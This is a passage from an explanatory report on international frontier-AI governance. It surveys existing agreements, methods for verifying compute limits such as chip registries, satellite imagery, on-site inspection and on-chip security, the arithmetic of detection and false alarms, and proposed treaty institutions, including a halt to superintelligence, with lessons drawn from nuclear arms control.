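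A smaller coalition could accept stricter rules, but it might cover very few frontier developers. If Britain insists on including the whole G20, it may end up with a text as general as the 2019 principles. A compromise may be possible. The companies that signed the White House accord in September already promised outside audits, and Trump's Super Intelligence Force has asked for incident reports. Washington might accept the same duties in a compact if each country carried them out under its own law and no international body supervised them.

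Politico compares Burnham's plan with the work of Gordon Brown, who hosted the G20 in London in 2009, during the financial crisis. Leaders there created the Financial Stability Board, which cannot bind anyone, but governments have since written many of its recommendations into law. Brown had an advantage Burnham lacks, because the crisis had already hurt every large economy and the American president wanted tighter financial rules.

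Burnham intends to outline his ideas in Miami, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Politico expects him to avoid a big move there and start private talks instead. King Charles has launched the Dumfries House Principles, under which developers and the businesses that deploy AI would share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles aren't meant as a basis for regulation. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia attended the launch on 4 December.

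### Which functions are missing

| Agreement or body | Shared science | Standards | Incident notice | Inspection | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US-China dialogue and channel** | Exchange of views | None | Agreed, not known to be working | None | None |
| **UN panel and Global Dialogue** | Yes | None | None | None | None |
| **AI summits** | International AI Safety Report | Voluntary promises | None | None | None |
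| **Network of AI institutes** | Joint tests | Shared test methods | None | None of its own | None |
| **Council of Europe convention** | None | Binding duties for states that ratify | None | None | Reports to other parties |
| **G7 and OECD** | Company reports | Voluntary code | Common format | None | Publicity |
| **World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed)** | Planned | Planned | Unclear | None in published plans | None in published plans |
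| **Paris declaration** | Shared repository promised | Common framework promised | Under consideration | Outside evaluation, with the company's support | None |
| **Manchester Compact (proposed)** | Unclear | Drafts due | Proposed | Independent checks proposed | None so far |

No international body can send inspectors to a frontier developer or penalise a state that lets one take excessive risks. The EU can do both, but only within its own market. International arrangements for reporting AI incidents consist mostly of promises and a reporting format. Cooperation is most developed in shared science, though the scientists involved see only what companies choose to show them.

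The models suggest that states would support a shared scientific report in any of the four games, even a deadlock, because reading one does not set a state back in a race. Inspection and penalties are useful only if states accept a limit that somebody might break. Signatures on the existing texts are therefore little evidence of whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

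People who want strong rules disagree about whether weak agreements help. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed the September appeals at the UN but wants every country to act immediately. The measures he wants include licences for AI companies, criminal liability for executives, a halt to recursive self-improvement and a ban on companies selling in markets whose safety rules they can't meet. A government could adopt most of these without waiting for a treaty. Diplomats might answer that officials are unlikely to agree on inspections if they have never exchanged an incident report.

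Environmental treaties offer an example for each side. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required little more than cooperation and research, but two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, which set binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The 1992 climate convention also began with general promises, and global carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half. The Montreal negotiators were helped by industry's ability to develop affordable substitutes and by members' agreement to stop trading the chemicals with countries that stayed outside. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute, but a group of countries that controlled the supply of advanced chips could limit access to countries that joined an agreement.

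## How compliance with an agreement could be checked

A state will find it hard to accept a stricter agreement unless it can check what other states' AI developers are doing. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might continue. Checks could give two states in a stag hunt the confidence to hold back, and states in a prisoner's dilemma need checks to detect cheating before they can penalise it.

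### What needs checking

Suppose several states agree that nobody may use more than 10^25 operations to train a model. Each would want to know that the others declare all their large training runs, that the declared runs stay within the limit, and that nobody is training a model at an undeclared site. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into four questions:

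1. Did the developer do what it declared?
2. Did that work comply with the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres also do something undeclared?
4. Are there any undeclared data centres?

A party to the agreement can get away with cheating if even one of these questions is answered poorly, so a system of checks is about as reliable as its weakest part.

Inspectors can check compliance only with rules about something measurable. They could establish that a training run used fewer than 10^25 operations, but that wouldn't show that the model was safe. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines verification more broadly, to include checking what a system can do and whether its developer tested it properly. Such claims are harder to check because tests for dangerous abilities are still unreliable.

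### Why chips are easier to control than software

A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive, and anyone who has it can copy it. The ideas behind it take up even less space. The chips needed to train a frontier model are much harder to hide, because they come from a few factories, use a lot of power and give off heat. Electricity is easy to measure, but it has so many other uses that a state accounting for all of it would have to look into almost every business in the country.

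*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the control of chips into three tasks: sending every new chip to a monitored site, finding existing chips at hidden sites, and making sure that monitored chips are used within the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten think the technical means for the first and last tasks already exist. As a last resort, states could halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips, or cut the power to a monitored data centre. An agreement with China would also have to cover Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC. Finding hidden chips is the hardest task, and it gets harder as the number of chips needed to break the agreement falls.

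The number of chips needed to reach a given ability falls as developers find more efficient ways to train models. If it fell to a third of its previous level every year, an ability that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and about 400 in five, even if the chips themselves got no better. Developers can also spread a training run over several distant data centres, so that no single site has to be large. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) cautiously assumes that spreading a run this way loses little efficiency. If so, an agreement would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

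Baker and colleagues conclude that states probably can't indefinitely prevent others from developing a particular AI ability. But checks on compute could give governments time to study the newest systems and prepare defences before many others can build such systems. States could gain more time by limiting chip production or large experiments with new training methods, though at a high cost.

### The main methods

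| Method | What it observes | What it misses | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry** | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Older chips with no record, false entries | Partly, in company and export records |
| **Location check** | Where a chip is | What the chip is doing | Visits yes; remote timing checks are new |
| **Satellite images** | Large buildings and their cooling equipment | Small or disguised sites | Yes |
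| **Power monitoring** | Large, steady electricity use | What the electricity is for | Yes, if power companies cooperate |
| **Inspectors on site** | Chips, cables and rooms | Software, and anything between visits | Yes, but no AI agreement uses them |
| **Workload records** | What a developer says its chips did | Small undeclared jobs | Mostly in research |
| **Security features on chips** | Which programs a chip ran | Anything done by someone who has broken the feature | Partly, but probably not secure enough |
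| **Interviews, whistleblowers and spies** | What staff know | Small, loyal groups | Yes |

### Registries and location checks

A registry would list the owner and location of every AI chip from the factory to its destruction, and inspectors would check random samples. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has already used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest but might leave around a million unaccounted for. The chips themselves are harder to find. Epoch had identified the buildings for only 15% of them, although it looked only for the largest sites.

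A trusted server can check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in Beijing. The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret key, or another chip near the server could answer for it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates these timing checks as new but not invasive, and in-person inspections as established but invasive. It suggests trying such methods on export controls first, because they could later serve an international agreement.

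### Satellites and power use

A state can use satellites to look for a rival's data centres without the rival's permission. The best clue is cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, whose program recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly enough to power 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It missed all four smaller ones. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

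For each size of site, the table gives their description and the time its chips would need for a training run, running at 40% of top speed.

| Size of site | What is visible from outside | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000 H100s** | A very large cooling plant | 3 days | 10 months |
| **10,000 H100s** | A cooling plant unusually large for the building | 1 month | 8 years |
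| **1,000 H100s** | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 10 months | 80 years |
| **100 H100s** | Nothing unusual; it fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years | 800 years |

How useful satellites are therefore depends on the limit that states choose. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above a certain size. Two set the limit at 10^27 operations, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. A single site too small for Clymer's program to find would take many years to reach 10^27, but 1,000 chips could reach 10^24 in a month.

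Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw about the same power day and night, while most businesses use less at night. But Bitcoin mines and some factories show the same pattern. Including smaller sites also quickly increases the number to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

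All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide sites. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret ones with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think a site with 100,000 would be hard to conceal.

A state might try to hide a data centre on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would not be. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Construction would also attract attention, since perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues think a state that wanted to cheat would more likely build underground or disguise the site as an industrial building.

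### Inspectors on site

Inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers and compare the cabling with the declared design. If they visit during construction, they can also look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Cameras designed to reveal tampering could cover part of the time between visits.

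AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked alongside staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That is plausible for a large run at a site the inspectors know about, but nobody can tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

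### Records of what the chips did

A developer could keep a record of each training run, including copies of the model saved at many points. Inspectors would choose segments at random, repeat them on chips they trust and compare the results. If 5% of the segments were false, checking 45 of them would give a 90% chance of finding at least one. Even an honest developer's results may match only approximately, and a developer might forge a record that passes, so the method needs further tests to detect forgeries.

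Repeating the declared work doesn't show whether the chips did anything else, but power meters could, because doing undeclared work as well would use more electricity than the declared work needs. Inspectors could also install network taps, which copy some of the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device to record a cluster's traffic in a way both sides could trust, but the device is so far only a schematic design.

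Measurements from outside a chip are imprecise. If they have a 5% margin of error in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the equivalent of 5,000 chips could be doing undeclared work, enough to reach 10^25 operations in about two months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that developers could also make training look like permitted work.

### Security features inside chips

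A chip can monitor its own work more precisely than an attached meter can. The chip could sign a record of every program it runs, or stop working unless it regularly receives a new licence. Some of the necessary technology is already on sale. Nvidia's chips, for example, offer confidential computing, which lets someone run a program on data they cannot see. Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to test models in a pilot with Anthropic.

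Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips could withstand a determined state. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features several times, and Intel reported 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's technologies in 2024. The United States and China would also each have to trust chips designed in the other country. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, so the chips might have to be replaced. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

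Separate devices attached to existing chips would be simpler, and both sides could examine them. Harack and colleagues agree that new features on chips would be slow to arrive, but are more hopeful about the confidential computing already available. Whoever issues licences could also switch off another country's chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

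### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

Many people work on a frontier model. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, there is a 78% chance that at least one person reports it when 300 know. When only 30 know, the chance is 14%. A state can therefore protect a secret project by keeping the team small, and this will get easier as AI does more of the work.

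Baker and colleagues suggest encouraging whistleblowers with anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings with inspectors. Interviews might also expose people whose stories don't match. Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other state's cooperation, and they have often told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, about violations. None of this needs new technology, but nobody knows how well it would work against a state that chose its staff carefully and watched them.

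### How much detection is enough

Checks don't have to catch every violation to deter cheating. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected, and gets no gain and a penalty P if it is caught. If d is the chance of detection, cheating has an expected payoff of (1 − d)G − dP. Cheating doesn't pay if

**d ≥ G ÷ (G + P)**

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 3, a 25% chance of detection is enough.

Several weak checks can together catch most violations. If five independent checks each catch 30% of violations, all five miss a violation about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so together they catch about 83%.

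That figure is too high if the checks share a weakness. For example, if four of the five cover only declared data centres, a hidden data centre faces only a 30% chance of detection. The gain from cheating may also be much larger. An 83% chance of detection deters a state only if the gain is less than about five times the penalty. A state that expected permanent dominance might value the gain at 20 against a penalty of 3, and deterring it would then require about an 87% chance of detection. Detection also has to come while other states can still respond, as in the repeated games described earlier.

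### What to do about an alarm

Suppose there are 100 honest sites, and each has a 2% chance of causing a false alarm each year. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, and there will be two on average. If there is also one real violator, whom the checks catch 83% of the time, only about 29% of alarms will be correct. Extra checks can make this worse. If five checks each had a 2% false-alarm rate, about ten of the 100 honest sites would cause a false alarm each year.

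A state that could be penalized despite following the rules would have less reason to follow them or to join the agreement. An alarm should therefore lead to a second check before any penalty. If the second check is as accurate as the first and independent of it, the chance that at least one of the 100 honest sites fails both is about 4%. The violator still has a 69% chance of failing both, well above the 25% needed in the first example.

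Baker and colleagues list responses to a suspected violation in order of severity. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, carry out a focused investigation, or demand more intrusive checks at the suspect site. If doubts remained, they could demand a temporary pause of the cluster, or states could impose a partial penalty. The agreement should set a short deadline for each step, because 10,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^25 operations in a month. It should also treat refusal to cooperate as a violation, because otherwise a guilty state would do best to lock the inspectors out.

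Even a confirmed violation may be the work of a company that deceived its own government. Baker and colleagues suggest giving governments a duty to report violations on their territory. If a government failed to report a violation it should have noticed, other governments would have some reason to think it was involved.

### Inspection and secrecy

The best evidence that a developer is complying includes its model weights, training data and code, which are also what a rival would most like to steal. Nuclear inspectors have faced similar problems. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on how the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies required a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

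Harack and colleagues propose a way to check a developer's work without handing its secrets to a rival:

1. Security features on the chips, or devices in the network, turn the data from each run into cryptographic commitments. These are short codes that reveal nothing about the data but would no longer match if anyone changed it.
2. The developer sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both states have helped to build and guard.
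3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the codes and test whether the run followed the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building, for example a pass or a fail.

Both states would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the hardware or hidden something in the tests. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of the version with network devices.

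If states don't trust such a system, there are cruder options. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests full access to everything the chips do or, as a last resort, switching the chips off and letting a rival's inspectors confirm it. A total shutdown is simpler to verify than a limit on training, because it is easy to check that a chip has no power. But the owner gives up much more, since it can't use the chips to run existing models either.

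Secrecy is an even bigger obstacle for military AI. Harack and colleagues expect checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious work. The US-China understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which Scott Bessent described in November 2026, would probably be just as hard to check.

### Lessons from nuclear safeguards

The IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material, visits sites, installs cameras, studies satellite images and takes samples. A swab from a wall can pick up particles of uranium that reveal undeclared work. Computing leaves no such residue, so AI inspectors would depend more on records and staff. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure has hardly changed in decades, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. But unlike uranium, a chip can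 carry a serial number and a secret key.

IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while they were inspecting the country's declared sites. After the programme was discovered in 1991, governments drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

Rival states have accepted intrusive checks before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles they let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make that treaty possible. A state that listed its data centres would give its rivals a list of targets, but it would reveal less than the superpowers did.

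### How long preparation would take

Harack and colleagues think states couldn't reliably check compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They estimate that engineers could design, build and deploy separate monitoring devices in as little as several months, while new features on chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute. These are expert judgements, and no one has tried to install such a system across rival countries. Baker and colleagues give no single date, but they expect that cheaters could get round the technical methods until research has made substantial progress.

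The more optimistic claims mostly concern cruder checks. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors, cameras and, if necessary, power cuts would be enough at known sites, but they leave out legal, commercial and political obstacles. States that need to act quickly could begin with chip counts, whistleblower programmes and strict limits on what the chips may do, then relax the limits as better devices became available.

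Governments can start preparing to check compliance before they reach an agreement. They could track chips, pay experts to try to defeat the monitoring devices, and keep AI data centres away from secret military sites so that inspectors could visit later. Tracking chips is the most urgent, because inspectors may later have to find any chip sold without a record.

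## Options for international institutions and treaties

Before states can inspect each other's data centres, they must agree on who sends the inspectors, who reads their reports and who acts on a violation. Researchers have borrowed ideas from the institutions that manage aviation, nuclear energy, particle physics and vaccines.

### Four problems and four institutions

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four model institutions, each of which deals with a different problem.

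| Institution | Problem | Existing model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commission on Frontier AI** | Governments lack shared facts | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Thin research and political pressure |
| **Advanced AI Governance Organization** | Developers act unsafely, and national rules differ | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), IAEA | Slow standards, and states that won't join |
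| **Frontier AI Collaborative** | Poorer societies can't get or use the best systems | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries | Useful systems can also be dangerous |
| **AI Safety Project** | Safety researchers work separately and repeat each other's efforts | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Companies guard their models |

The commission would have less research to assess than its climate counterpart. The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was thin. Ho and colleagues suggest that smaller, less formal panels might do better, since a large panel might also argue for so long that its findings were out of date. The UN's panel of 40 experts falls somewhere between these smaller panels and the IPCC.

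A governance organisation could collect states' own reports, as the Paris climate agreement does. It could be more intrusive by auditing national regulators, and more intrusive still by inspecting data centres itself. Broad membership would make its standards more legitimate but slower to write, so companies might replace their frontier models before the standard meant for them appeared.

The collaborative would buy or develop AI for people whom companies neglect, such as speakers of languages that existing models handle badly. It could also reserve its systems for countries that accept safety rules. Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would help much in places that lack internet connections, trained staff and local companies.

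A joint safety project makes sense because safety research benefits everyone, which gives each company and country a reason to leave it to others. But the project might draw researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, where their advice could matter most.

One organisation could do several of these jobs, but some are incompatible. For example, the secrecy an inspection agency needs would undermine a scientific commission, which has to be open to be believed.

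### Seven designs

Most of the detailed proposals deal with unsafe conduct. They differ in whom they include and in what would make a state join and comply.

| Design | Members | Who decides | Reason to join | Response to violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Certification** | Any state whose regulator passes | A board of frontier and other states | Trade with members | Members ban imports and chip sales |
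| **Inspection agency** | Ideally all states | A board with seats for leading AI states | Technical help and reassurance about rivals | Referral to the UN Security Council |
| **Benefits for restraint** | All states, in two classes | Mostly the leading states | Chips and useful AI | Loss of the benefits |
| **Joint laboratory** | States that pay for it | A council of members | Shared results and compute | Loss of membership |
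| **Allied club** | The United States and its allies | Mostly the United States | Chips and a share in the technology | Denial of chips |
| **Cartel** | The United States and China | Both must agree | The rival's restraint | The other resumes racing |
| **Halt** | The United States and China, then everyone | The United States and China, each with a veto | Lower risk and supervised use of chips | Sanctions, then disruption |

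### Certifying national regulators

ICAO, a UN agency, sets aviation standards and audits national regulators, but it can't ground planes; governments do that. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet ICAO standards and can ban their airlines if they don't. China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if the rules they were issued under meet ICAO's minimum standards.

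In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies, after checking that each had adopted common safety rules and could enforce them. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

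Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few founding members could be enough to draw in other countries. Suppose the rules would cost one country 20% of its export earnings, a second 35% and a third 50%, and each joins once members buy more than that share of its exports. If the founders buy 25%, the first country joins. If each new member adds 15 percentage points, the group then buys 40%, which brings in the second country, and then 55%, which brings in the third. If the founders bought only 15%, no country would join.

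Trade bans also hurt the states that impose them, so each member would prefer that the others enforce them. Trager and colleagues would make the bans a condition of certification. A member that kept importing from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, so members could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. They cite a study that found treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. But states may be more willing to attach trade measures to treaties they already support, which would explain some of the difference.

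Because national regulators would deal with the companies, no foreign inspector would need to see a model. That would protect secrets, but every country would depend on regulators who may be too close to a national champion. For example, the FAA had approved Boeing's 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane two days before the FAA did. Unlike a plane crash, a reckless training run might not become public.

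Two other gaps are harder to close. Customs officers can't tell whether a factory designed a part with an uncertified model. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a dangerous project to its defence ministry. Trager and colleagues would start with civilian AI because private companies do most frontier development and military agreements will take longer.

States could review each other's AI rules without a treaty, as governments do with money laundering rules in the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which publishes lists of countries whose rules are weak. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that financial regulators work through banks, whereas a company that trains models on its own chips has no such intermediary. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes how the international aviation and shipping bodies combine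 standards, audits and accident investigations, but concludes that AI governance can't simply copy existing institutions.

### An inspection agency

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would spread the benefits of AI and check that nobody misuses it, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. The agency would grow out of the existing network of AI institutes, which would start with joint tests and work up to trial inspections of data centres.

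Belfield thinks the agency could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, because few others can afford frontier training. This assumes that better models will keep needing more compute.

The IAEA guarantees board seats to the ten countries most advanced in atomic energy, and an AI agency could do the same for the leading AI states. Enforcement would be harder. The IAEA can't punish anyone, so it refers serious violations to the UN Security Council. It reported North Korea in 1993, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. The United States and China could each veto Security Council sanctions against themselves, so an AI agency could report violations by either country, but other states would have to decide for themselves how to respond.

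### Benefits in return for restraint

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 offers civilian technology to states that promise not to build weapons. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate disarmament.

Belfield's version, a Secure Chips Agreement, would let a country import the best chips only if it met the inspection agency's standards. The supply chain is suited to this kind of control. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have fewer manufacturers than any of the items nuclear suppliers control, which each have between 6 and 59. Hatz describes a related proposal, "NPT+", that would let a limited number of states have advanced AI, set norms for its use and share the benefits with other states.

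Sharing AI with states that agree not to race may help them cheat. If a state has a 15% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and racing costs 5, then racing is worth 10 to it. An offer of shared AI worth 12 should persuade it to stop. But if the shared AI would double its chance of winning to 30%, taking the offer and racing anyway is worth 12 + 25 = 37, unless it is caught. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test.

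Enrichment level distinguishes nuclear fuel from weapons material. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons typically need about 90%. AI has no such clear line, since a model that helps a chemist find a medicine may also help someone find a poison.

An AI treaty of this kind would also fail to slow the most dangerous race, the one between the United States and China. If those two could continue while everyone else stopped, the treaty would only slow the spread of frontier AI to other states. Those states would have good reason to object, because a loss of control over AI would harm them wherever it happened.

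### A joint laboratory

CERN's member states pay according to their national income, have one vote each on its council, and share the results. Ho and colleagues suggest this model for safety research only. In a more ambitious version, member states would build frontier AI together so that they had no reason to race each other.

A joint laboratory ends a race only if its members close their own frontier projects. CERN never had to secure such a commitment, because particle physics has little immediate commercial or military value and no member had to give anything up. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would be tempted to keep its own project in case the joint one failed, and if every member did so, the laboratory would be one more competitor in the race.

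Rivals sometimes build things together. China, the United States, Russia and the EU are all members of ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor in France. They signed the agreement in 2006 and planned to switch the reactor on ten years later, but in 2024 the project postponed the start of research to 2034. A similar delay in a joint AI project might suit people who want AI to develop slowly, provided nobody outside the project was building it faster.

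### A club or a cartel

A club of allies would leave China out, at least at first. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies to carry out the largest training runs at well-protected sites. He thinks it would be more legitimate and less adversarial than a project run by one country or company. Agreements with adversaries come last in his plan. Hatz describes another club, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict the supply of chips to outsiders.

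A club of the United States and its allies can agree quickly, and its members already control most of the chip supply chain. But China would see a joint project as an attempt to win the AI race. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a hostile rival that falls behind but still has a chance may take more risks. According to Ho and colleagues, clubs also make decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist other countries later.

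A cartel is a group of producers who agree to limit output. In an AI cartel, the United States and China would slow AI development together and stop anyone else from overtaking them. Both would gain some safety and keep their lead over everyone else, so this design may appeal most to their self-interest. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in August 1967, when they presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva.

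Cartels tend to break down because members cheat or outsiders expand. An AI cartel would face both dangers and would have little claim to represent other countries. Their governments might reasonably suspect that "safety" was an excuse to keep them out of a profitable industry.

### A halt to superintelligence

The most demanding proposals would stop the most advanced AI development everywhere. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft that draws on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more detailed.

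Scher and colleagues argue that a limit has to come well before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers don't know how to make a superintelligence pursue the goals they want, and nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do before training it. If developers stop too late, a dangerous model already exists, and inspectors have to control everything people do with it as well as any further training. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, since regulators of nuclear power act on far smaller risks. People who worry more about unemployment, war or concentrated power could support a halt for their own reasons.

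The draft sets limits on training according to the number of operations:

- up to 10^22, anyone may train without permission;
- from 10^22 to 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run;
- above 10^24, training is illegal, apart from exceptions such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

The upper limit is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Existing models could stay in use, but developers could train them further with no more than 10^23 operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building within 120 days. Hobbyists could keep their machines, because 16 H100s running at 40% of top speed would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

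The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and the design of better AI chips. Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they make an exception because more efficient training would weaken the limit on compute. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, then in five years a legal training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 today. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to track through interviews and whistleblowers. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, and AI researchers left unemployed by the ban could receive similar help.

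An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body would run it day to day. Its director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would last only 30 days unless the Council approved it. States that joined could keep using AI chips under supervision, while those that stayed out would lose access to them and might face sanctions. As a last resort, members could disrupt a project that was heading for superintelligence, which would carry the risks of war described earlier.

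The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years successfully solving control problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence.

The harm a halt would do depends on what AI would otherwise achieve. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a 20-year halt would result in 120 million deaths that AI could have prevented. If the halt also lowered the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points, it would save about 400 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive, on average. The halt would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the risk by roughly 1.5 percentage points. On these numbers, someone who thinks the risk of extinction is under 1% should oppose the halt even if it would eliminate that risk. Counting future generations would greatly strengthen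 the case for a halt.

The draft agreement's weakest point is that it needs two rivals to keep agreeing for years. Either could block a medical training run to gain an advantage in a trade dispute, or refuse to tighten a limit that new methods had made too loose. A halt would also make cheating more valuable, because a secret project would have no open competitors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement.

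Most countries would also need a new kind of law, one that bans AI systems based on what they can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 127 prohibitions on AI, but most covered things like manipulation or harm to children, which other laws already forbade. Only a handful of places had capability-based bans. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their proposal doesn't exist yet, so they suggest starting with transparency and building up to the full agreement in stages.

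### What the nuclear age teaches

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

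The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bombs banned and destroyed first and controls introduced later. At the end of the year the plan won ten votes in the UN's atomic energy commission, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Hatz reports two explanations for the failure of the American plan to control atomic weapons. Benjamin Boudreaux and others think Moscow saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe also blame the emerging Cold War, excessive secrecy, domestic politics and states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, so he might have rejected any plan. But the order of the steps would have been a problem even for two sincere governments. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open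 its territory while the United States still had bombs, while the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before it could inspect other countries.

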